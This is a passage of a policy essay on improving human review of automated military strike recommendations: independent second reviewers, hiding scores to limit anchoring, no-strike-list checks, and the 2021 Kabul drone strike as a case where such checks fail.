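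Adding a second reviewer is the remedy most likely to catch more errors while making each reviewer feel less responsible. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75 percent. If both rely on the same mistaken phone record, they may catch no more than one would. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision and should use a different source where possible. Requiring both to sign their own written reasons might stop each from leaving the responsibility to the other, though nobody has tested this.

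Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a view should reduce anchoring. But if the score is well calibrated, never showing it would deprive reviewers of a guide to the weak cases. A supervisor could use the hidden score to give doubtful files more time, as long as reviewers can't guess the score from the time they get.

Automatic checks probably do the most good for the least effort when the target is a building, especially if they use current maps and no-strike lists, which record protected places such as hospitals and schools. Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". These checks are much weaker for people and vehicles. Just Security describes the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children.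 No map would have shown that the car was harmless. Automatic checks also don't make an officer feel more responsible, and may make the officer feel less responsible if a green light on the screen seems to settle the matter.

Armies could also tell reviewers what later checks found about the strikes they approved. Reviewers would learn which kinds of recommendations tend to be wrong, and would find it harder to think of approval as paperwork. Some would learn that they had helped kill a family by mistake, so armies would have to expect distress and probably some resignations.
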